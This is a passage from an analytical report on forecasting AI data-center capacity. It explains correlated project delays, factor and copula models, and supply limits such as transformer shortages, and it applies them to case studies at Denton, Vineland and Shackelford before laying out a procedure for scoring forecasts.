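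| | Independent | Shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 GW | 6 GW |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Chance of 3 GW or less | 0.65% | 15% |
| Chance of 8 GW or more | 5% | 18% |
| Capacity with at least an 80% chance of being reached | 5 GW | 4 GW |

The chance of a very bad result, in which six or fewer projects open, rises from less than 1% to about 15%, although no project's own forecast has changed. Almost all of that 15% comes from bad years, when the chance is 61%.

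The forecast distribution has two peaks, a larger one near 7 GW and a smaller one near 3 GW, and 4.5 GW is less likely than 3 GW. The standard deviation doesn't show this. Reporting "6 GW, plus or minus 2" would suggest that any shortfall below 6 GW is most likely to be small. Giving the forecast for each kind of year, along with the chance of each, is more informative.

### The effective number of projects

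The pairwise correlation follows from the chance that two projects both open on time, which is 0.75 × 0.7² + 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.39. For independent projects it would be 0.6², or 0.36. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single project gives:

ρ = (0.39 − 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.125

A correlation of 0.125 sounds negligible, but 20 projects form 190 pairs. If *n* projects each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their total is:

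variance of total = n σ² × [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

*Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) uses this formula for sudden swings in the power that several data centers draw from the grid, and it works equally well for delays. The term in brackets is the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Dividing *n* by it gives the *effective number* of independent projects:

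effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ) = 20 / 3.375 ≈ 6

The total is as variable as if the 10 GW came from about six independent projects. Adding more projects does little to reduce this variability, because the effective number of independent projects cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 8 here. Dividing the same 10 GW among 200 sites of 50 MW raises the effective number only to 7.7.

The effective number of independent projects reproduces the standard deviation but not the chance of a bad year. Six independent projects of equal size would deliver 3 GW or less only 4% of the time, compared with 15% in the example. The effective number is useful for quickly checking whether a long list of projects offers much diversification, but it doesn't replace simulating the shared condition.

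NASA relied on diversification when it budgeted individual projects at the 50th percentile of cost. It expected about 70% confidence that the whole program would stay within budget, because savings on some projects would offset overruns on others. Smart (2009), in *The Portfolio Effect And The Free Lunch*, tested this with cost data from 112 missions. For ten independent projects with normal, fairly narrow cost distributions, funding each at the 61st percentile gave 80% confidence in the total. With the skewed distribution he found in the data, the same confidence required funding each project at the 75th percentile, or at the 77th if project costs also had a 20% correlation.

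Diversification has a real benefit, although Smart calls it a myth. Percentiles make the benefit look smaller than it is. On his own cost curve, funding a project at the 77th percentile instead of the 80th saves about 8% of its budget, which is still far less than NASA was counting on. Smart also warns that correlations rise in a crisis, when one shortage of money or parts affects everything. This warning matters more for data centers. A value of ρ measured in calm years will be too low for crisis years, when the forecast matters most.

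### Sites of different sizes and odds

A large campus makes the total less predictable than its share of the project count suggests. If *s* is the size of each site, the starting number of equal-sized projects is:

n = (Σs)² / Σs²

A 10 GW list with one 3 GW campus and 14 sites of 0.5 GW is equivalent to 8 equal projects instead of 15. With ρ at 0.125, the effective number falls to 4.3 and the standard deviation rises to 2.4 GW. This assumes the whole campus opens at once. If it opens building by building, as Abilene did, the forecaster can enter each building separately, with a high correlation between them.

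Sites also have different chances of opening. *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty* (Dong, Talkington and Xie, 2026) tests what happens when planners of power lines count only the likely sites and ignore the rest. In one example, seven data centers of 3 GW each might be built on a simplified model of the mid-Atlantic grid. Five have an 80% chance and two have a 10% chance.

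| Planning rule | Yearly cost of new lines | Energy the grid can't supply in a year if all seven appear |
|---|---|---|
| Assume all seven will appear | $43.6 million | 0 |
| Count only the five likely ones | $3.3 million | 132,570 MWh |
| Keep all seven with their probabilities | $18.5 million | 12,956 MWh |

Keeping the probabilities also gave the lowest average total cost across 157,212 combinations in which the planner's probabilities were wrong. In this example, the shortcut gives a capacity forecast of 15 GW, while the expected total is 12.6 GW.

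Dong and colleagues assume that the projects are independent and leave correlation for later work. In their example, the chance that all seven appear is 0.8⁵ × 0.1², or 0.3%, if they are independent, but it could be as high as 10% if the same conditions favor them all. A planner who relied on the 0.3% figure would build too few lines if the true chance were 10%.

### Simulating shared risks one at a time

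With 20 projects, a forecaster setting every pairwise correlation by judgment would need 190 numbers, which might be inconsistent. For example, if delays at sites A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do delays at B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. GAO recommends avoiding this problem by modeling the causes instead.

*Use of the Risk Driver Method in Monte Carlo Simulation* (Hulett, 2013) describes the *risk-driver method* for the activities of a single project. The analyst lists the risks, gives each one a probability and a range of effects on duration, and links it to every activity it could affect. A computer then simulates the schedule thousands of times. If a risk occurs in a run, the simulation multiplies the durations of all the activities linked to it by the same factor, which produces the correlations between their durations.

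In Hulett's example, the only risk to two activities has a 50% chance of occurring and affects both, so their durations are perfectly correlated. When he adds risks that each affect only one of them, the correlation drops to 37%.

The method also shows which shared risk causes the most delay. In Hulett's simulation of building a space probe, the P80 was 359 days later than the planned date. Removing the risk of problems with congressional funding brought the P80 forward by 135 days, because that risk affected nearly every activity. Then removing an over-ambitious testing schedule brought it forward by only 49 days, although that problem was certain to occur and had a larger effect on the activities it touched. For data centers, too, a moderate shortage that affects most sites may cause more delay than a severe one at a single utility.

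The same method can combine risks from regions and suppliers. Suppose each site has a 75% chance of opening on time if nothing goes wrong. Each supplier has a 25% chance of a problem that lowers its customers' on-time rate by 40 percentage points, and each region has a 25% chance of one that lowers the rate by 20 points. If these problems occur independently, every site still has an overall chance of 60%, and the correlations are:

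| What two sites share | Pairwise correlation ρ |
|---|---|
| Supplier and region | 0.156 |
| Supplier only | 0.125 |
| Region only | 0.031 |
| Neither | 0 |

If 20 sites of 0.5 GW are spread evenly over two suppliers and two regions, the effective number of independent sites is 8.3 and the standard deviation of total capacity is 1.7 GW. If all of them use one supplier, the effective number falls to 5.5 and the standard deviation rises to 2.1 GW. Finding out who supplies each site can therefore change the forecast more than a better estimate of a single correlation would.

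Some direct evidence supports regional factors, though it comes from power plants. Wright (2026) compared solar projects on either side of the boundaries between districts of the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues some of the permits these projects need. When an office's other workload rose by one standard deviation, projects took three to five months longer to get through the interconnection queue. The extra work didn't change how many projects developers built. This fits a common regional factor, since neighboring projects waited different lengths of time depending on which office they shared. Johnston, Liu and Yang (2026) found that long interconnection queues delay engineering studies, so generator projects slow one another down. In their model, entry fees reduced the number of requests but not the average wait, so new fees may not soon weaken the link between projects' delays.

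### Delays in months, and the trouble with the Gaussian copula

So far the simulation has treated each site as either on time or late. To forecast capacity at several dates, it has to draw a delay in months for each site while keeping the delays related. A *copula* does this by linking the sites' separate delay distributions without changing any of them. Banks use copulas to estimate how many borrowers will default together.

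The simplest version is the one-factor Gaussian model, which *Copula-Based Factor Model for Credit Risk Analysis* (2020) describes for loans. Each site *i* gets a score:

Uᵢ = αᵢ Z + √(1 − αᵢ²) εᵢ

*Z* is the shared condition, ε is the site's own luck, and both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading α measures how much the site depends on the shared condition. Two sites' scores have a correlation of αᵢαⱼ, so for 20 sites the forecaster needs 20 loadings instead of 190 correlations. Each score corresponds to a point on the site's own delay distribution, with 0 giving the P50 and 0.84 the P80.

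The table applies this to 10 GW of sites that all have 24-month plans and follow the curve fitted earlier to Ansar's data center figures. The loadings give each pair of scores a correlation of 0.3, and every developer finishes its site.

| Shared condition | Expected by month 30 | Expected by month 36 | Expected by month 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable (Z = −1) | 6.5 GW | 9.2 GW | 9.9 GW |
| Normal (Z = 0) | 4.0 GW | 7.8 GW | 9.5 GW |
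| Poor (Z = 1) | 1.8 GW | 5.5 GW | 8.4 GW |
| Very poor (Z = 2) | 0.6 GW | 3.0 GW | 6.3 GW |

The gap between favorable and poor conditions shrinks from 4.7 GW at month 30 to 1.5 GW at month 42 because most of the missing capacity is delayed rather than canceled. A forecast of capacity on one date can therefore be very uncertain even if the forecaster is fairly sure how much developers will eventually build.

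The correlation of the scores differs from ρ for opening on time. In the earlier example with 20 projects, a score correlation of about 0.20 gives the same ρ of 0.125. The mean and standard deviation also match, but the chance of 3 GW or less is about 10% instead of 15%, because the Gaussian model spreads conditions smoothly from good to bad, while the original example puts a quarter of all years in a distinctly bad state. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) warns against assuming that a correlation describes dependence as fully for other distributions as it does for normal ones.

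Another weakness of the Gaussian copula is that it treats sufficiently extreme delays as almost unrelated unless the correlation is perfect. Suppose two sites' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and one site has a delay so long that the chance of one at least that long was only 1 in 20. The other site then has a 24% chance of an equally unlikely delay. That chance falls to 13% for 1-in-100 delays and 5% for 1-in-1,000 delays.

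An import ban or a war would delay many sites at once, so the longest delays would be the ones that sites shared. One way to model this is with a Student *t* copula, which allows joint extremes. With four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance that one site has a rare, long delay when another does never falls below about 25%, however rare the delay. Another way is to add the extreme event to the simulation as a separate risk with its own small probability. The second is easier to explain and debate, because readers can challenge a 3% chance of an import ban more easily than a choice of copula.

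### When suppliers set the total

All these models assume that each site's chance of opening depends on conditions and luck, but not on whether other sites open. This assumption fails when a scarce part limits the total. If 10 GW of sites are otherwise ready but factories deliver only enough transformers for 6 GW, then 6 GW will open, because transformers that don't go to one site go to another.

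If all 20 sites have an equal claim on those transformers, each still has a 60% chance of opening, but exactly 12 will open, so the standard deviation of the total is zero. The pairwise correlation is −1/19, or about −0.05, because one site opening slightly lowers the chances of the others.

Uncertainty about the total then comes from factory output. If factories have a 75% chance of supplying 7 GW and a 25% chance of supplying 3 GW, the mean is again 6 GW. The table compares this with the shared-condition model.

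| | Shared condition | Supply limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.0 GW | 1.7 GW |
| Pairwise correlation ρ | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Chance of 3 GW or less | 15% | 25% |
| Mean after adding 10 more sites to the list | 9 GW | 6 GW |

The supply limit has the lower correlation and the smaller standard deviation, yet it gives a higher chance of a very bad year. A forecaster who measured ρ from past openings and put it into a factor model would underestimate that chance. Adding sites to the list causes an even larger error, because under a supply limit ten more announcements add no capacity.

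*The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke, 2026) describes a similar limit within a single project. If a team of specialists is short of staff, the lost hours set the total delay across the tasks that need the team, so a longer delay for one task means less delay for the others.

In practice the forecaster has to estimate both limits and take the smaller one in each run of the simulation:

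capacity opened = min(capacity of sites otherwise ready, capacity the equipment can serve)

Taking the smaller of the two averages instead would overstate the capacity that opens. Suppose ready sites are equally likely to be enough for 4 GW or 8 GW, and so are available transformers. Both average 6 GW. But if they are independent, 8 GW opens only when both are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise 4 GW opens, so the average is 5 GW.

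A regional forecast must also include the region's share of national supply. S&P Global's *Gas turbine, copper supply seen as near-term data center constraints in PJM* (2026) reports that a consultant to PJM named copper and gas turbines as possible constraints on data center growth. PJM accounted for about 12% of US turbine orders in 2025. If its share rises while factory output stays the same, fewer turbines are left for other regions.

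Few of these limits are rigid, because AI companies can outbid other buyers, use temporary equipment or change designs. But a supply limit would explain how a total can stay steady while individual sites fall behind schedule. That may be one reason SemiAnalysis's North American forecast barely moved, although the firm may simply have expected the delays.

One run of a full simulation would then go as follows:

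1. Draw the shared conditions, such as a transformer shortage, a regional permitting backlog or an import ban.
2. Decide whether each developer ever finishes its project, with lower chances if the shared conditions are bad.
3. Draw each site's delay from its own distribution, shifted by the conditions that affect it.
4. Add an allowance for projects missing from the list, and apply the same shared conditions to it.
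5. If a part is scarce, let sites open only until it runs out, starting with the buyers that have reserved slots.
6. Record the capacity open at each date of interest.

After 10,000 runs, the share of runs below 3 GW is the forecast probability that capacity will be below 3 GW. Step 4, the allowance for unlisted projects, is easy to get wrong. A fixed allowance of 4 GW would make bad years look better than they are, because a shortage delays unlisted projects too.

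### A shared shock or shared optimism

If only 6 of 20 projects open on time, a transformer shortage may have delayed the others, or every developer may have promised a date that was too early. The low on-time rate is more likely to continue if the promised dates were the problem.

GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* distinguishes shocks from doubt about how good the original schedule was. In its example of building a house, "inspectors are unavailable" is a shock with a 30% chance of happening, and if it happens, the affected work takes 25–100% longer. "Schedule estimating error" represents doubt about the schedule itself. It applies in every run and changes durations by −5% to +15%.

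If the forecaster knows how optimistic the dates are, they can correct for it by lowering the on-time rate for every site, which adds no correlation between sites. Using the overrun records already makes most of this correction, so adding an optimism factor with a negative average would count it twice. Uncertainty about the size of the bias still acts as a common factor, because any error in estimating it affects every site.

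Uncertainty about the average on-time rate matters more in longer forecasts. In the example with 20 projects, suppose the true average rate is equally likely to be 50%, 60% or 70%. This uncertainty accounts for about 14% of the variance in a forecast of one year's 10 GW. Over four years with 10 GW due in each, it accounts for about 40%, because good and bad years partly cancel out while the error in the average rate repeats every year. Past results can reduce this uncertainty, but they are much less useful for predicting when the next shortage will start.

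### How little a few years reveal about ρ

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of ρ for data center delays. US solar farms offer a rough comparison, because the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) asks developers every month whether their expected online dates have changed. The 2020 figure comes from Axios (2025), and the others come from EIA's *U.S. electric power sector reported fewer delays for new solar capacity projects* (2024) and *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date* (2025).

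| Period | Share of planned solar capacity reporting a delay |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 10% |
| 2022 | 23% |
| 2023 | 19% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 25% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 20% |

The share peaked at 33% in December 2022. pv magazine (2022) attributed delays and cancellations that year to a shared cause, shortages of solar modules. The United States had also extended its tariffs on imported solar products that February.

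These five numbers have a mean of about 19% and a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. Dividing the variance by 0.19 × 0.81, as in the example with 20 projects, gives a ρ of about 0.02. But with only five observations, the usual 95% range for the variance allows a ρ anywhere from 0.008 to 0.18. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the periods as unrelated and because the five numbers mix annual averages with single quarters.

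The monthly shares also understate how much capacity misses its planned opening date. In the first half of 2022, developers reported delays for about 20% of planned solar capacity in an average month, but less than half of what they had planned for those six months opened, according to EIA's *Utility-scale solar projects report delays* (2022).

Yearly totals for US power plants have been steadier. EIA (2018) reports that additions in 2014 were within about 1% of what developers had planned at the end of 2013. In 2017, 78% of the planned capacity opened on schedule, and plants that were not in the plan or opened early raised the total to about 83% of the plan. Solar additions in 2024 were 31 GW, or 86% of the planned 36 GW. In 2025, developers added 53 GW across all plant types (EIA, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026). That was 83% of the 64 GW they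 had planned for the year, even though they gave that figure halfway through it (EIA, 2025).

None of those four years was nearly as bad as the bad year in the 20-project example, but that is weak evidence that such years don't occur. If one year in four is bad, there is a 32% chance that four years in a row will be good, and a forecaster who saw only those years would estimate a ρ near zero. Data centers are also fewer and larger than solar farms and depend on fewer suppliers, so their delays are probably more correlated.

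Lenders have faced the same problem for much longer and have far more data. GlobalCapital's *Empirical Asset Correlations* compares six methods of estimating the correlation between companies in the same industry, with results from 8% to 26%. All six give higher correlations within industries than between them. These are correlations of scores, like the αᵢαⱼ in the copula, so they shouldn't go directly into the formula for the effective number.

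Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, found large biases in the common estimators at realistic sample sizes, and large gains from restricting the model, for example by making several groups of borrowers share a parameter. Rosenow, Weißbach and Altrock, in *Modelling Correlations in Portfolio Credit Risk*, found that a single factor described the correlations between industries well, but that even this simple model was very uncertain when fitted to short records. A data center forecaster with three or four years of results has too little data to estimate separate factors for every region and supplier, and has to base them instead on knowledge of which projects share which bottlenecks.

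Treating different kinds of data center projects as alike can make the measured correlation, ρ, too low, and more data won't correct it. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) shows this for borrowers. Suppose half the sites on a list have a 90% chance of opening on time and half have a 30% chance, and the yearly on-time rate has a variance of 0.03. Treating them all as 60% sites gives a ρ of 0.03 / 0.24, or 0.125. But the average variance of a single site is 0.15, the mean of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, so ρ is closer to 0.03 / 0.15, or 0.20. Sorting projects by stage of construction before measuring ρ avoids most of this error.

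Leaving ρ out amounts to assuming independence, as Smart (2014) points out for cost estimates. It is better to repeat the forecast with several values of ρ. The table does this for the 20 projects, keeping the chance of a bad year at 25% and changing only how much worse a bad year is than a good one.

| ρ | Effective number | Standard deviation | Capacity with at least an 80% chance | Chance of 3 GW or less |
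|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.1 GW | 5 GW | 0.65% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 1.5 GW | 4.5 GW | 6% |
| 0.125 | 6 | 2.0 GW | 4 GW | 15% |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.6 GW | 2.5 GW | 24% |

A range of 0.05 to 0.25 is a reasonable judgment for sites that share major suppliers. The solar record supports the lower half, and the smaller number of suppliers is a reason to include the upper half. A forecaster could report a mean of 6 GW and a 6–24% chance of 3 GW or less. If a decision requires a single probability, averaging the probabilities for the three values above zero gives 15%.

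Wu and colleagues avoid probabilities because they consider the joint distribution of delays in a one-off project practically impossible to estimate. Instead, they look for the few shared causes that would do the most damage if they occurred together. Ranking causes one at a time isn't enough to find them. Suppose 3 GW of sites can run on either grid power or their own turbines. Neither a late power line nor a turbine shortage would delay these sites on its own, but the two together would delay all 3 GW. This kind of stress test doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't replace the forecast, but it can find combinations that a simulation with the wrong correlations would treat as negligible.

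## Updating the forecast as sites are built and scoring it

A capacity forecast should change as sites reach or miss each construction stage. Outsiders can follow most stages through satellite images, permits and company accounts, sometimes months before a developer admits a delay. The same evidence later shows whether the forecast was accurate.

### Signs of progress

The table ranks the signs by how much they help to predict the opening of a site due within about a year.

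| Sign | What it tells a forecaster | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Energization and heat from the chillers | Crews are testing or running the site | Faint or intermittent heat may come only from tests |
| Chillers | How much of the building could run | Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling outside |
| Substation or generators | Whether the site could have power | Generators may be temporary or lack a permit |
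| Company and state filings | Expected dates and reasons for delay | A company may report several sites together |
| Shell and roof | Opening is perhaps five months away | Wiring and cooling can take longer |
| Permits and power agreements | Whether the site can open at all | Plans can change after approval |
| Cleared land | Work has started | The land may sit empty for months |

For a site two or more years away, permits and power agreements matter most, because there are no chillers to count yet.

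### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company statements and other databases. It dates land clearing and roof construction with free satellite images, which arrive about every three days unless clouds block the view. These images are too coarse for counting cooling fans, so it also buys sharper ones, but only occasionally. A building may therefore reach a stage weeks before an image shows it.

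The number and type of cooling units then give an estimate of IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW. When Epoch AI knows a site's chip count, it can multiply it by the server power per chip and add 14% for other IT equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies rarely publish these counts.

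Product specifications suggest that a cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of reference values from other sources. That range probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference values. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an impossible 1.5 GW.

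Epoch AI's coverage is also uncertain. In September, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 44% of the world's AI computing power. By December 3 the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Under that range, the missing sites could hold from about a quarter as much computing power as the covered ones to more than twice as much. The database is therefore better for checking the dates of large sites than for estimating the world total.

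### Denton, Texas

The promises below about Core Scientific's conversion of its Denton site for CoreWeave come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, and most of the capacity figures come from Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*.

| Date | Promise or observation |
|---|---|
| Third-quarter 2024 results | Core Scientific plans to begin delivery at its CoreWeave sites by mid-2025 |
| Fourth-quarter 2024 results | It promises CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025, and reports permit problems and a redesign |
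| May 31, 2025 | The first 8 MW starts running at Denton |
| Second-quarter 2025 filing | Core Scientific reports delays from weather and construction |
| October 29, 2025 | Satellite images show several buildings without chillers |
| December 31, 2025 | 67 MW is running |
| March 2, 2026 | 131 MW is running |
| July 3, 2026 | 262 MW is running |

Core Scientific met its first promise, but with only 8 MW. The 250 MW target covered all its CoreWeave sites, so Denton's record alone isn't enough to calculate the exact overrun. But Denton was by far the largest part of the plan, with 260 MW under contract, and it reached that level about six months after the deadline.

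An outsider had reason to doubt the target in early 2025, when the company reported the permit problems and the redesign. By October 29, two months before the deadline, the missing chillers made a delay almost certain.

### Vineland, New Jersey

DataOne is building this 300 MW campus for Nebius, which rents the capacity to Microsoft. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the dates up to February 2026 from company statements and satellite images.

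| Date | Promise or observation |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | DataOne promises 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | DataOne moves the first delivery to August |
| September 2025 | An executive says delivery of the 50 MW building is imminent, but images show chillers for only 25 MW |
| About October 2025 | The first 25 MW is ready |
| December 15, 2025 | Crews are still installing the other chillers |
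| January or February 2026 | The full 50 MW is ready |

The first 25 MW was about three months late, and the full 50 MW was four or five months late. The overrun for the full 50 MW was more than 150% when measured against DataOne's four-month plan and about 75% when measured against the September date.

In September 2025, the building still lacked chillers for three-quarters of the 100 MW promised for December. This showed that it was far from finished and very unlikely to meet that date.

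Nebius said in April 2026 that it had delivered every batch for Microsoft on schedule, according to Wallstreetcn's *Short on Power, People, and Equipment* (2026). That could be true, because the agreement called for a first batch by the end of 2025, later than DataOne's public target of July.

Power then became the main problem. DataOne had ordered 400 MW of engines from a manufacturer of cruise ship engines but couldn't get an air permit for them (Cleanview, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*, 2026). In August, Simon published drone footage of the site running on more than 60 generators without permits (*One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*, 2026). Nebius switched on its first block of fuel cells in October (Scott, *Nebius Group (NASDAQ: NBIS) Powers Up First Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Block*, 2026),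 and residents filed a class action on December 2 (Scott, *Federal Lawsuit Over Generators*). A forecast for this site therefore needs to include the probability that it loses power after opening, as well as the probability that later phases are late.

### Shackelford County, Texas

The Stargate campus that Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI has the most disputed schedule of the three.

| Date | Promise or observation |
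|---|---|
| August 2025 | Vantage promises the first building in the second half of 2026, as crews clear land |
| December 2025 | Vantage breaks ground and keeps the same date |
| January 18, 2026 | Steel framing has just started on one building |
| Early April 2026 | SynMax expects the first building in December 2026 at the earliest, and at the end of 2027 at a typical pace |
| April 14, 2026 | Three buildings have steel frames, and crews are roofing one of them |
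| June 11, 2026 | Epoch AI projects that the first building will be running by January 1, 2027 |
| June 29, 2026 | A state filing gives February 15, 2027 as the completion date for one building |
| July 8, 2026 | Epoch AI's forecast for the first building is now August 15, 2027 |

Vantage Data Centers made the original promise, which w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) repeats. Wallstreetcn's account of the Financial Times investigation gives SynMax's dates.

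OpenAI and Oracle said in April that the work was on schedule. Part of the disagreement is about which milestone the dates refer to. Vantage's promise and the state filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), refer to the finished building, while the August date in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* is for having chips running.

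If the February date holds, Vantage will hand over the building about six weeks late, an overrun of roughly 9% on the schedule measured from August 2025. February would be much closer to SynMax's earliest date than to its typical one. But February is also a developer's estimate, and no other building on Epoch AI's list has an earlier completion date.

The January image already showed little slack in the schedule. At Abilene, about nine months passed between the start of vertical construction and the arrival of the first chips, and Cleanview has measured no faster build. At that pace, Shackelford would have received its first chips in October 2026. By April, there was better evidence from SynMax's test of other projects, in which 79% of the capacity promised for a date between SynMax's earliest and median estimates was late. An outsider could then have put the chance of a late handover near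 80%. The June filing, six months before the deadline, made a late handover close to certain.

The filing also explains why Epoch AI's forecast moved by more than seven months in less than four weeks. A forecaster who relied only on satellite images would have kept the January date longer.

### A large site that opened on time

In November 2025, Epoch AI used construction progress and permit applications to forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin would open in March 2026. Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists no running capacity at the site on January 28 and 450,000 H100e on April 16. The first phase therefore opened at most about two weeks late, and it may have opened early.

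An outsider could have predicted this four months ahead. Fairwater was on time relative to an independent forecast, but it may not have met the date Microsoft first promised. Microsoft also paused construction on the campus's second phase in January 2025, so one campus can have both an on-time phase and a delayed one.

### How much longer a late project will take

If a site is already *t* months late and there is no other news about it, the expected remaining delay depends on the shape of the delay distribution.

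If delays follow an exponential distribution, an unfinished project has the same chance of finishing each month, so its expected remaining delay stays constant. A project expected to need six more months on its due date is still expected to need six more months when it is a year late.

Under a power law, the chance that the delay exceeds *x* is proportional to x^(−a). For a project that is already *t* months late, the chance of exceeding *x* is (x / t)^(−a). Adding up these chances for every *x* above *t* gives:

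expected remaining delay = t / (a − 1), for a > 1

With *a* = 3, the expected further delay is six months for a project that is already a year late, and a year for one that is already two years late. The exponent *a* describes the tail probability, so it is 1 less than the α in the earlier density formula.

The table compares these two rules with the curves for data centers and dams, using a 24-month plan. Each figure is the number of months remaining for projects that eventually finish.

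| Months late | Exponential with a mean of 6 | Power law, a = 3 | Data center curve | Dam curve | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 17.4 | 11.6 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 5.1 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 4.1 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

On the data center curve, a very late project is close to finishing, but on the blend of the data center and dam curves, it is far from finishing. Long delays are much more common among dams, so the dam curve gets more weight in the blend as a project gets later. The two curves start with equal weight, and by the time a project is two years late, the dam curve has 89% of the weight.

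The expected time remaining also depends on whether the power law describes the delay or the total duration. The exponent for IT schedules, α = 3.3 (so *a* = 2.3), describes total duration. In month 36 of a 24-month plan, the expected time remaining is therefore 36 / 1.3, or about 28 months. Using the 12-month delay instead would give only about 9 months.

A project that is running late is also more likely never to open. If a project had a 10% chance of never opening at the start, and the blended curve describes the projects that do finish, the chance rises to 26% when the project is a year late and 52% when it is two years late.

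Direct evidence should override these averages. At the end of 2025, Denton was behind schedule but half its campus was energized, so counting the remaining chillers was a better guide than any tail formula. The formulas are most useful for a site where nothing visible has changed.

### When one delay should change other forecasts

A delay at one site is evidence about other sites only if they may share its cause. In the earlier example with 20 projects, each had a 70% chance of opening on time in a good year and a 30% chance in a bad one, and a quarter of years were bad. When one site is late, Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that another site on the list will open on time.

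| News | Chance of a bad year | Another site's chance of opening on time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 60% |
| One site opens on time | 13% | 65% |
| One site is late, cause unknown | 44% | 53% |
| Three sites are late, causes unknown | 81% | 38% |
| One site is late because of the shared shortage | 100% | 30% |
| One site is late for a purely local reason | About 25% | About 60% |

Finding the cause of one delay can therefore be worth more than hearing about two more late sites.

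Denton's delay seems to have had both shared and site-specific causes. The GB200 redesign was a reason to lower the forecast for other buildings designed for the same chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that a transformer exploded at the site. That would be a reason to change other forecasts only if the same transformer model failed elsewhere or the replacement came from another project's order.

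A regulator can delay many sites at once and then release them together. Texas stopped approving permits for data center gas plants for two months in the autumn of 2026. It approved about 5 GW in the week it resumed, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026), including a permit for the Shackelford campus. During the pause, a forecaster should have lowered the odds of on-time completion for every Texas site that still needed a gas permit, but not for sites that used grid power or already had a sufficient permit. The pause probably didn't delay Shackelford's first building, because an earlier permit covered 709 MW and each building needs about 200 MW.

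The risk remains because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on January 19, 2027, has promised to pause data center permits. She says she can't stop projects that already have them, and Thomas expects Texas to approve another 4 to 8 GW before she takes office. Getting a permit by then could therefore matter more for a site than how far along its buildings are.

Some delays spread between sites because the sites share workers. Wallstreetcn reports that SemiAnalysis president Doug O'Laughlin said contractors building for OpenAI compete for the same people. Abilene and Shackelford are only 20 km apart, so if work at Abilene runs late, fewer electricians are free to move to Shackelford. As Abilene finishes, work at Shackelford may speed up.

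A delay at one site may also have little effect on its customer's total capacity. Denton had been late, but CoreWeave still passed 1.7 GW of active power in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baxtel's *CoreWeave*. The company's goal was to reach 1.7 GW by the end of the year.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasters are tempted to remember their accurate forecasts and to score against baseline dates that have moved. A fixed scoring procedure helps prevent both mistakes.

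1. Save a dated copy of the forecast. For each phase, record the size, unit, milestone, P50, P80 and chance of opening on time.
2. Record each outcome as a range, from the last evidence that the phase wasn't running to the first evidence that it was.
3. Count how many phases opened by their P50 and P80. About 50% and 80% should have done so. Phases that are still unfinished after those dates count as misses.
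4. Score the on-time chances with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for on time, 0 for late). If a site is late, a 90% forecast scores 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36, and lower is better.
5. Compare the average score with that of a simple rule, such as giving every site a 60% chance.
6. Count misses with a shared cause as fewer independent tests.
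7. Score the total capacity separately, since early and late sites may cancel out.

Epoch AI lets anyone download its database, so forecasters can keep old copies. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis doesn't publish its model. Outsiders can therefore score only the predictions SemiAnalysis chooses to release. It correctly predicted that CoreWeave would reach 1.7 GW, but its year-end forecast was probably too low, since CoreWeave reached that threshold a quarter early.

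A tracker's figure for current capacity may be an old projection whose date has passed, so it has to be confirmed with other evidence, such as the company's results. For example, Epoch AI's page for CoreWeave's Helios site lists 132 MW as current, but that is the figure it had projected for June 30, 2026, and the latest satellite image on the page is from June 17. Sources can also disagree about whether a building is open. In June, Cleanview reported that Abilene's third and fourth buildings weren't online, but Epoch AI's table lists them as running from May 23.

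### Scoring Epoch AI's 2025 forecast

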